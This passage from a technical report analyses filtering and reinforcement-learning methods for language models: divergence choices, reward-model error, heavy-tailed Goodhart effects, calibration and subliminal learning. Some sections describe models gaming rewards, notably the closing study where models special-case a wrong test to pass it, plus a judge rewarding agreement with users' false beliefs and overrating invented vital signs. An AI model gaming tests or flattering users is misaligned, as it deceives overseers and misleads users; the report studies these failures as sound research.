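which is proportional to the negative forward-KL gradient for a target proportional to the reward. (Without holding the divisor fixed, the objective would be a constant.) The remedy therefore replaces the expected-reward gradient with a forward-KL one. Its target has no base model, like that of reward-augmented maximum likelihood, and with a verifier it gives every correct outcome the same probability.

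### Theorem proving between the two divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the forward-KL method of the previous section as part of a wider study of how the choice of divergence affects precision and coverage. They took about 10,000 solvable Lean problems, held out 200 for testing and trained a 7-billion-parameter prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, on the rest. The target was always the base model restricted to correct proofs.

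They varied the divergence using the α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. Each sampled proof gets the weight

(p(y)/π_θ(y))^(1−α) − 1

with the same cap of 10 as before. If the target makes a proof 49.5 times as probable as the learner does, the first term is 49.5 at α = 0, 7.0 at α = 0.5 and 1.2 at α = 0.95. Close to α = 1, it is about 1 for every correct proof and 0 for every wrong one, so the method becomes almost the same as REINFORCE on the verifier's reward.

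| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.95 | 68.6% | 84.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |

(This version of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and with it the per-prompt weighting described earlier.)

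Without a penalty, GRPO gained almost 15 points in pass@1, but the base model caught up at about 16 attempts and solved 11 more of the 200 problems at 256 attempts. GRPO made many problems of medium difficulty easy, while some hard ones became unsolvable within the sampling budget. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. On one problem examined closely, the GRPO-trained model produced the same proof 16 times.

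With the target fixed, raising α increased precision and usually reduced coverage, so the choice of divergence does seem to matter. But every run lasted 200 steps, and a low α may preserve coverage partly by changing the model more slowly. Comparing the low-α model with an earlier GRPO checkpoint that has the same pass@1 would test this. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest a different test, raising α gradually during training. If the resulting model keeps more coverage than one trained at high α throughout, the training path matters. Otherwise, the likelier explanation is that a model too limited to match the target exactly has different optima for different values of α.

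Factors other than the divergence account for some of the variation in the results. ReMax, another reinforcement-learning method run without a penalty, reached 69.5% and 84.5%. It had nearly the same precision as GRPO but solved seven more problems with 256 attempts, and the two methods differ mainly in the baseline they subtract from the reward.

Kruszewski and colleagues didn't run rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It isn't among the baselines or in the appendix's table of training settings, and their appendix connects it to forward KL only by a derivation. Their closest run sets α = 0. Unlike pooled filtering from a fixed base model, that run draws new proofs from the learner at every step, caps its weights and aims to count every problem equally.

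The 88.0% pass@256 at α = 0 is therefore at best a prediction for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A direct test wouldn't take much more compute, since 200 steps of 512 proofs amount to about ten proofs per training problem. With ten samples per problem, the base model would find no correct proof for about 60% of the problems it solves 5% of the time, so training on a fixed pool of its samples might well reduce coverage on hard problems.

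### RAFT against GRPO and PPO

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT on mathematics with several reinforcement-learning methods, including PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and iterative DPO (direct preference optimisation). PPO trains a second network to estimate expected reward and clips large updates, while iterative DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

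They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on problems from Numina-Math, which contains about 860,000. In each iteration, RAFT and GRPO sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
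| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT came close to PPO but finished 4.0 and 2.5 points behind GRPO. It samples from the current model in each iteration, so its target distribution changes as the model is trained. The results therefore apply to repeated filtering and don't show how a single round from a fixed base model would perform.

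Unweighted RAFT is a better guide to the forward-KL objective than RAFT++. RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO on the Qwen model, which Xiong and colleagues take as evidence for the strength of rejection sampling. However, the importance weight in RAFT++ turns the forward-KL gradient into the policy gradient, as an earlier section showed, so RAFT++ is close to clipped reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward. Yao and colleagues describe RAFT-type methods in general as a special case of REINFORCE.

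Without clipping, the weighted version did worse than ordinary RAFT, so the weight alone doesn't explain the improvement. Xiong and colleagues attribute the worse result to occasional very large ratios.

The study also doesn't show how the methods compare on coverage, because it reports average accuracy and not pass@k. Studies also define RAFT differently. Xiong and colleagues typically keep every correct response. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), which compares RAFT with REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, instead uses the original rule of one response per prompt, so hard prompts get relatively more weight.

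### What rejected responses add

GRPO also trains on wrong responses, lowering their probability. Xiong and colleagues used REINFORCE with rewards of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones to test how much this contributes.

Giving wrong responses a reward of −1 instead of 0 doubles the average policy gradient but doesn't change its direction. If r is the 0/1 reward, the −1/1 reward is 2r − 1. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged because E_πθ[∇log π_θ(y)] = 0, so only the factor of 2 affects it.

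The wrong responses do affect the noise. Suppose every response's gradient has the same length G. The table gives the average squared size of one draw's contribution, in units of G², after scaling each reward to give the same average gradient. In the last column, the developer subtracts the prompt's average reward.

| Accuracy on the prompt | Right answers only (0/1) | Rewards of −1 and 1 | Average subtracted |
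|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

On a hard prompt, training with the −1/1 reward is about five times as noisy as training on right answers alone. At 5% accuracy, all four responses are wrong 81% of the time, and the update then lowers the probability of those responses without having a correct one to make more likely. On easy prompts, including wrong responses helps, because they remove most of the noise when the average reward is subtracted.

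This fits Xiong and colleagues' main ablation on the Llama model. Discarding prompts with only wrong responses gave REINFORCE its largest improvement, while discarding those with only right ones helped little. Their Reinforce-Rej method, which discards both kinds, reached 56.4% accuracy on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, about the same as GRPO. Since GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, a prompt whose responses all receive the same reward contributes nothing to its update. Xiong and colleagues conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from this implicit filtering, and that dividing by the standard deviation has little effect.

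One of their results is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. They tried REINFORCE with only the mean subtracted, which removes the update from all-wrong prompts just as GRPO does, but this version didn't improve the training reward and moved further from the initial model. Subtracting the mean also changes the relative weights of right and wrong responses on mixed prompts, which might be the cause. The ablation shows that all-wrong prompts hurt REINFORCE with −1/1 rewards, but it doesn't fully explain GRPO's advantage.

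RAFT never trains on prompts whose sampled responses are all wrong, so leaving them out can't explain why GRPO beats it. Xiong and colleagues point instead to the entropy of the model's output. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy fell quickly and its progress slowed after about 100 iterations. GRPO's output stayed more varied, and it eventually overtook RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues infer that training on wrong responses helps maintain exploration.

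A further test weakens this inference. Raising the upper clipping limit of RAFT++ from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model made its entropy more stable and improved its performance late in training, although it still used only correct responses. The limit stops the update for a token once its probability has risen by a set factor, which matters most for tokens that were improbable to begin with. At least part of the slowdown therefore came from clipping and not from the lack of wrong responses.

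### Does the target or the divergence reduce diversity?

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL and consider the filtered target sound. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity depends mainly on the target distribution, and that common settings define a narrow one.

Their argument starts from the ratio of two responses under p:

log [p(y₁)/p(y₂)] = log [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

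A small β greatly magnifies differences in reward. With β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two solutions' probabilities by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays at the base model's value, so changing β cannot promote a correct solution that the base model writes one-fifteenth as often as another.

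They also work out the β at which two responses become equally probable. In one simulation, the first of two peaks has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the base model, and the second has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95) = 0.132

and the trained distribution does switch from favouring the first peak to favouring the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

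*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the penalised optimum gives every response a nonzero probability whenever the base model does. The paper concludes that the model can't collapse, but it still can in practice, because a probability 10⁴³ times smaller than another is effectively zero.

Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse if all high-reward responses have high probability, so they count a 15-to-1 ratio between correct answers as a failure. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the base model's variety, and the filtered target does that by definition.

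The filtered target can't explain why GRPO solved fewer Lean problems than the base model at 256 attempts. Every correct response is at least as probable under this target as under the base model, so a model that reached it would do at least as well on the training problems for any number of attempts. The loss must have another cause, such as imperfect training, poor transfer to the test problems, or the lack of a penalty, without which GRPO has no unique target.

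The run with a penalty supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that regularisation strength matters more than direction. GRPO at β = 0.1 still corresponds to reverse KL, but its results (60.7% and 87.0%) were close to those for forward KL (61.8% and 88.0%). The run's target distribution can't explain this result either. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct proof by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a perfectly fitted model would solve any training problem that the base model solves 1% of the time more than 99% of the time. Even allowing for imperfect transfer to the test problems, 60.7% suggests that the model stopped well short of its target. The penalty probably preserved coverage by keeping the model from moving closer to that target.

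A difference in terminology adds to the confusion. When GX-Chen and colleagues compare forward and reverse KL, they usually mean the direction of the penalty between learner and base model. Replacing the usual penalty with β KL(π0 || π_θ) does not produce the forward-KL objective of this report. They prove that its gradient is not in general the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, and that its optimum has the form

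β π0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. With a verifier, this also preserves the proportions among correct responses, but it removes wrong ones much less completely. For a base model that is right half the time and β = 0.2, the forward penalty leaves 9% of the probability on wrong responses, compared with 0.7% for the usual one. GX-Chen and colleagues treat STaR and RAFT separately, as approximations to the forward KL considered here.

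Their own remedy changes the target. Mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA) picks a good response z that the base model finds probable and gives every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β · [log π0(z) − log π0(y)]

Inserting this in the tilt cancels π0(y), so all good responses become equally probable. GX-Chen and colleagues report better quality and diversity for language models and for models that generate molecules, with either direction of the penalty. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer could aim for the same target by weighting each accepted response by 1/π0(y), and removing duplicates moves the data towards it. For long texts, a uniform target would be undesirable, because a correct solution has very many awkward variants that the base model would almost never write, and together these would receive most of the probability. In practice, MARA reweights only the responses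 that the learner samples, which limits the problem.

According to the 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the KL penalty has a more nuanced role, since it determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises. The approximation could therefore matter more, and the Lean results suggest that it does matter.

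Results can also depend on where the training samples come from, as well as on the target and the direction of the KL. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to ICLR 2026, proves that reinforcement learning from a learned reward model and direct maximum-likelihood training on the same preferences have the same optima if the policy and the reward model can express the same preferences and optimisation is exact. In an experiment on summarisation, with GPT-4o as the judge, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time after DPO on fixed pairs, and 56.1% after the same number of DPO steps with the same loss function on its own new samples. If filtering uses samples from a fixed base model and reinforcement learning uses samples from the learner, we therefore can't attribute the whole difference in their results to the direction of the KL.

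The choice of which parameters to train can also affect diversity. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps an image generator frozen and trains a second model to choose its random input, minimising the reverse KL to a reward-tilted distribution of inputs. With four-step sampling, this raised the reward while preserving more variety than policy-gradient training of the generator itself. Freezing the generator limits its outputs to those it could already produce, so a reverse-KL method can preserve diversity when the model has less freedom to change.

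## What does filtering pass on when the reward is wrong or incomplete?

A verifier filter acts only on what the verifier measures. Accepted responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model, so any other property of the responses carries over into the target. If T is such a property, its share of the target is

p(T) = π0(T) · P(accepted | T) / Z

Suppose 30% of a model's responses are long-winded. If these pass the verifier as often as the others, 30% of the target distribution is also long-winded. If they pass 60% of the time and the others 40%, their share rises to 39%. When the verifier makes mistakes, wrong responses can also pass the filter.

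### False positives

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right response and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 draws, the filter keeps 100 right responses and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of the training data is wrong. A learner that fits the filtered distribution is right 69% of the time, up from 10%, but the verifier accepts all of its responses.

As with the flawed reasoning discussed earlier, the share of accepted responses that are wrong is highest on hard prompts. With the same verifier, it is 5% for a prompt the model gets right half the time and 83% for one it gets right 1% of the time.

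Further rounds of filtering reduce the share of wrong responses only if the verifier's mistakes vary between rounds. A deterministic verifier accepts the same wrong responses every time, so the target distribution stops changing and the share stays at 31%. If the verifier instead accepts each wrong response at random 5% of the time, a second round lowers the share to 2.2% and a third to 0.1%. Adding a second verifier has the same effect as a second round with random errors, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

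For reasoning, a right answer with faulty working is also a false positive. Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no questions, yield many poor rationales, and they leave filtering these out as an open problem. Their CommonsenseQA results allow a rough estimate of how common such rationales are. GPT-J answered 36.6% of the questions correctly with worked examples in its prompt. If it either reasoned soundly and was right or picked one of the five options at random, 43% of its accepted rationales came from guesses. They also note that simple heuristics, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30% accuracy without any reasoning. If the model used such heuristics instead of guessing at random, the estimate would be 74%.

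Zelikman and colleagues found signs that STaR improves rationales. They took 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the rationales for ten questions each. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationale above the original model's (p = 0.039). This improvement doesn't follow from the target distribution for a single prompt, which keeps good and bad accepted rationales in their original proportions. It probably came from training on other questions. The workers also preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones, which Zelikman and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of getting good rationales from people.

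A developer can estimate how many accepted responses are wrong by checking a random sample of them by hand. With 100 responses and a true error rate of 31%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Sampling easy and hard prompts separately matters more than having a large sample, because an overall average can hide hard prompts on which most accepted responses are wrong.

### How a stronger tilt selects for error

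A learned reward can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the reward model's error. The tilted target is then proportional to

π0(y) · exp(V(y)/β) · exp(X(y)/β)

so the tilt favours high error exactly as it favours high quality. If V and X are independent and normally distributed under the base model, the tilt raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. With standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.5 for error, a tilt at β = 1 raises average quality by 1 and average error by 0.25. At β = 0.25, the increases are 4 and 1. A fifth of the apparent gain is error at either strength, but a stronger tilt still improves the responses.

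Quality can fall as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. It uses a "gold" reward model to represent true quality and trains proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 of the gold model's comparisons. Selecting among more samples by the proxy could lower the gold reward even when the proxy's training labels were clean. The problem was worse with 25% label noise and with less training data.

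### When the error has a heavy tail

One explanation is that very large errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, the model's average quality also stays close to the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

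The proof constructs such a model. Write F̄(t) for the base model's probability of scoring above t.

1. Raise the probability of scoring above t from F̄(t) to c/t, and scale down the other responses to make room.
2. The promoted responses all score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average reward.
3. The KL divergence from the new model to the base model is at most about (c/t) · log(1/F̄(t)).
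4. For a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this cost goes to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, which gives an average of 1.5. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the average error rises to 16.5 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average is still 16.5, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a divergence that small can raise its average by at most 0.024.

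Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models by assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. They reweight whole responses by their reward and derive the token probabilities from the reweighted distribution. This part of the argument does not require error and quality to be independent.

The construction concerns reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the penalty would fail to discourage such a model. It is less of a threat to filtering, because the base model in the example produces an error above 1,000,000 only once in 10¹⁸ draws. Kwa and colleagues prove a separate result for conditioning on U ≥ t, which is what a threshold filter does. They assume that

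- error and quality are independent;
- quality has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, under which the sum of two independent errors is large mainly because one of them is;
- the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error.

As the threshold t rises, the average quality of the accepted responses then returns to the base model's average. A response of quality v passes if its error exceeds t − v. When the error is heavy-tailed and t is large, the probability of passing is almost the same for every moderate v, so passing the filter carries almost no information about quality. The rest of the proof shows that responses of extreme quality are too rare to affect this limit.

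The table combines the error from the example with normally distributed quality (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The last column instead uses a normally distributed error with the same mean and standard deviation as quality.

| Threshold | Share kept, heavy-tailed error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error | Average quality, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.75 |
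| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 | 5.10 |

With the heavy-tailed error, raising the threshold improves quality at first and then reduces it. Going from 3 to 10 would lose most of the benefit. The acceptance rates at these thresholds are ordinary, so this problem can occur with a feasible number of draws.

### Do bounded rewards escape?

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. As explained earlier, the reward always has a maximum when responses have limited length, so they treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

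The theorem does not apply to a clipped reward, but clipping does not remove the reward's errors. Suppose a developer clips the heavy-tailed reward in the example at 10. As β goes to 0, the target becomes the base model restricted to responses with U ≥ 10, whose average quality is 0.31, as in the table. A verifier's reward is also bounded, and 31% of the responses it accepts can still be wrong. Clipping can also discard useful information, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent, for which rare large gains and losses matter.

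A light tail is not enough either if error depends on quality. For light-tailed and independent errors, Kwa and colleagues state that average quality grows without limit as β goes to 0. Their written proof assumes the limit it sets out to establish, but the result follows directly from the factorised target above, because quality then has its own exponential tilt. (The tails have to be light enough for the target to exist at every β.)

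Kwa and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the error depends on quality. Quality is normally distributed, and the error is zero except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where it has mean 0 and variance 4. The reward is unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores almost all go to mediocre responses, since only those have errors. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the responses that pass approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest error to pass. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops improving quality.

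To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward while diverging from the original model by 13.35 nats, whereas the theorem describes large gains with little divergence. These reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality explains why others have seen quality fall. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and other reward models could behave differently.

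### Choosing which responses to check

If the reward model overrates a rare kind of response, a developer may not see any examples before training makes them common. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling to find these responses before training. An expert labels a few responses, the developer uses the labels to correct the automatic judge, and the corrected judge is used in training.

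Their bound shows which responses are worth labelling. Write h for the true reward, r for the corrected judge and ρ for the distribution of labelled responses. The regret is how far training on r falls short of training on h, measured by penalised true reward. In this report's notation,

regret ≤ (1/(2β)) · C · Var_ρ(h − r)

where C is the largest density ratio between ρ and any of the tilted distributions on the path from r to h. The variance can be small just because ρ rarely produces the responses that the judge overrates, but C is then large.

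The true reward is unknown, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward close to the current judge j. The envelope gives each response the highest probability that any of the corresponding tilted distributions would give it, and then renormalises. This minimises the worst-case value of C. Let s be the response's probability under the model trained on j. If the correction to the judge has a standard deviation of at most M and a range of at most S, the envelope is proportional to

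s / [s + (1 − s) · exp(−σ/β)], where σ = min(M/√(s(1 − s)), S)

With two possible answers at 90% and 10%, S/β = 4 and M too large to matter, the envelope gives them 54% and 46%, so rare answers become much more likely. For long texts, this effect depends heavily on the choice of S. If every response has a probability of around e⁻²⁰⁰ and S/β is not also around 200, the formula multiplies them all by nearly the same factor, and the envelope is almost identical to the model trained on j.

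In their clinical experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the reference labels in place of physicians, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The table shows the results after 128 steps of DPO, averaged over three runs.

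| Notes labelled | At least three invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight from the base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

About 1.6% of the base model's notes are of this kind, so a sample of eight contains none 88% of the time, and the corrected judge usually keeps its error. The error doesn't need to be large to make these notes much more common. In a tilted distribution, scoring them 2.7β higher than the others raises their share from 1.6% to 19.8%. Envelope sampling improved only slightly on the untrained model, so in this test it mainly prevented damage.

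A second experiment computed the tilted distribution exactly. A model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before the tilt and 37.7% after it. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on draws from the base model left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on draws from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labeling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model. This fits the paper's theory, which predicts that sampling from the base model needs about 1/0.03, or 33, times as many draws.

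Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that a developer typically can't verify the assumption that the true reward is close to the judge's. If the judge overrates some response by more than S allows, the guarantee no longer covers it.

### Pessimistic reward models

Another repair needs no new labels. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrain the reward model to give low scores to responses that its training data doesn't support. Their method, PET, looks for the reward r that minimises

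[average r of best-of-n responses − average r of reference responses] + λ · (prediction loss on human preferences)

where best-of-n uses r itself to choose. The bracket pushes down whatever the current reward model likes best. The loss term stops it from pushing down responses that people are known to prefer. (They write β for λ, which is not the tilt temperature.)

1. Train a reward model on human preferences in the usual way.
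2. Draw n responses per prompt and select the highest-scoring one.
3. Adjust the reward model to lower the scores of the selected responses relative to the reference ones, while keeping the preference loss small.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and then train the language model on the final reward.

Adversarial methods normally have to train a second model to find the reward model's weaknesses. Xu and colleagues don't need one because selecting by r gives the highest average r of any best-of-n rule, so step 2 already finds the worst case among those rules. Under standard assumptions, they prove that best-of-n with the pessimistic reward performs comparably to best-of-n with any other reward, provided the preference data covers the responses that the other reward selects.

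On a summarisation dataset, best-of-n with the pessimistic reward beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the original reward. PPO without a KL penalty is a more demanding test, because best-of-n limits the KL divergence by itself. In that test, the model moved far from the dataset's distribution and still performed about as well as DPO and two other methods, or better.

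PET changes the reward and therefore the target distribution. It lowers high scores for responses unlike anything in the preference data, which helps against the rare large errors discussed above. But if the human raters consistently preferred confident mistakes, the preference loss would keep the scores of those mistakes high, and the filter would still pass them on.

### Calibration after STaR

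Even a perfect verifier does not measure some properties, such as whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained six models on MATH for three rounds. They asked each model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so lower is better.

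| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, STaR | ECE, base | ECE, STaR | ECE, EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

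STaR had mixed effects on calibration in Yeom and colleagues' results, although they write that it consistently makes calibration worse. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for three models and fell for three, and only Qwen-3-4B's changed much. On GSM8K, that model's ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.099 after STaR.

The tilted-target account is consistent with either outcome. It fixes the probabilities of solutions to the training problems. The question about correctness never appears as a prompt in STaR's training data, so training can affect the model's answer to it only through shared parameters.

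The account is more informative about the proposed remedy, EPICAR, which keeps STaR's filtered solutions and adds a second task. In this task, the model sees every sampled solution and learns to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it is right. Maximum likelihood on these unfiltered labels fits the true probability that a solution is right, so a perfect fit would be calibrated on those samples. On MATH, EPICAR separated right answers from wrong ones better than STaR for all six models. Its ECE was lower than STaR's for four of them and higher for the two smallest, and on GSM8K it raised the ECE of Qwen-3-8B from 0.215 to 0.364. Calibration on the training samples therefore doesn't transfer reliably to new problems.

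### Traits in filtered numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model receives a prompt saying that it loves an animal, then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter keeps only the responses that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. A student model then trains on 10,000 of these without the teacher's prompt, and the experimenters ask it about its favourite animal.

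The student usually trains through LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves 8.9% of the time. The table shows how often it named them after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. "Qwen" and "ChatGPT" refer to system prompts that tell the model it is one or the other.

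| Prompt in training | Prompt in test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The preference mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. There was no effect for dolphins at any rank, nor was there one for the Llama 3.1 model.

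The account predicts that any influence of the prompt on the choice of digits will survive filtering, because the proposal is the teacher with its prompt and the filter checks only the format. But the target is a distribution over numbers and doesn't determine what the student says about animals, so the account allows subliminal learning without predicting it. Training all the weights gives the student at least as much freedom to fit the numbers as more restricted fine-tuning does, yet the preference doesn't transfer when all the weights are trained.

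If teacher and student start as the same model, correcting for the removed prompt with the importance weight π0/q should keep the student from learning the preference, because the target becomes the student's own distribution over well-formatted numbers. An earlier result is consistent with this. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues eliminated the effect by excluding the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differ.

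### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) applies a similar design to reasoning. The tasks are programming problems in which one test case is wrong, and a model "hacks" if it writes a special case to pass that test. In the post, Azarbal describes sampling responses under a prompt that encourages hacking, keeping only the honest solutions, and training on them without the prompt. GPT-4o-mini made ten attempts at each problem, and the final set had 146 responses. Azarbal searched the set by hand and removed two or three hacks that an automatic judge had missed.

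Training on these honest solutions still made some models hack more, including GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. All the models the post compares hacked more after this training than after ordinary training, which left the prompt in place.

The reasoning in the kept responses suggests why hacking increased. Half of them mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% recognised that a test was wrong. The filter checked only the final code, so it kept reasoning that the prompt had encouraged, as the account predicts. However, a learner that fitted the distribution of kept responses perfectly would never hack on the training problems. The increase in hacking must therefore come from an imperfect fit or from how training carries over to other problems. The account is consistent with this increase but does not predict it.

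A simple calculation shows how both results can occur. Suppose a model hacks only when its reasoning focuses on the tests.

| | Test-focused reasoning | Hacks, given such reasoning | Overall hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Model A, after | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Model B, before | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Model B, after | 60% | 25% | 15% |

Both models learn to hack less often when they think about the tests, but model A starts to think about them much more. If this explanation is right, training for longer should eventually lower hacking on the training problems, as a commenter on the post suggests. Training on the code without the reasoning would test the explanation more directly. If the increase came from the reasoning, it should mostly disappear.
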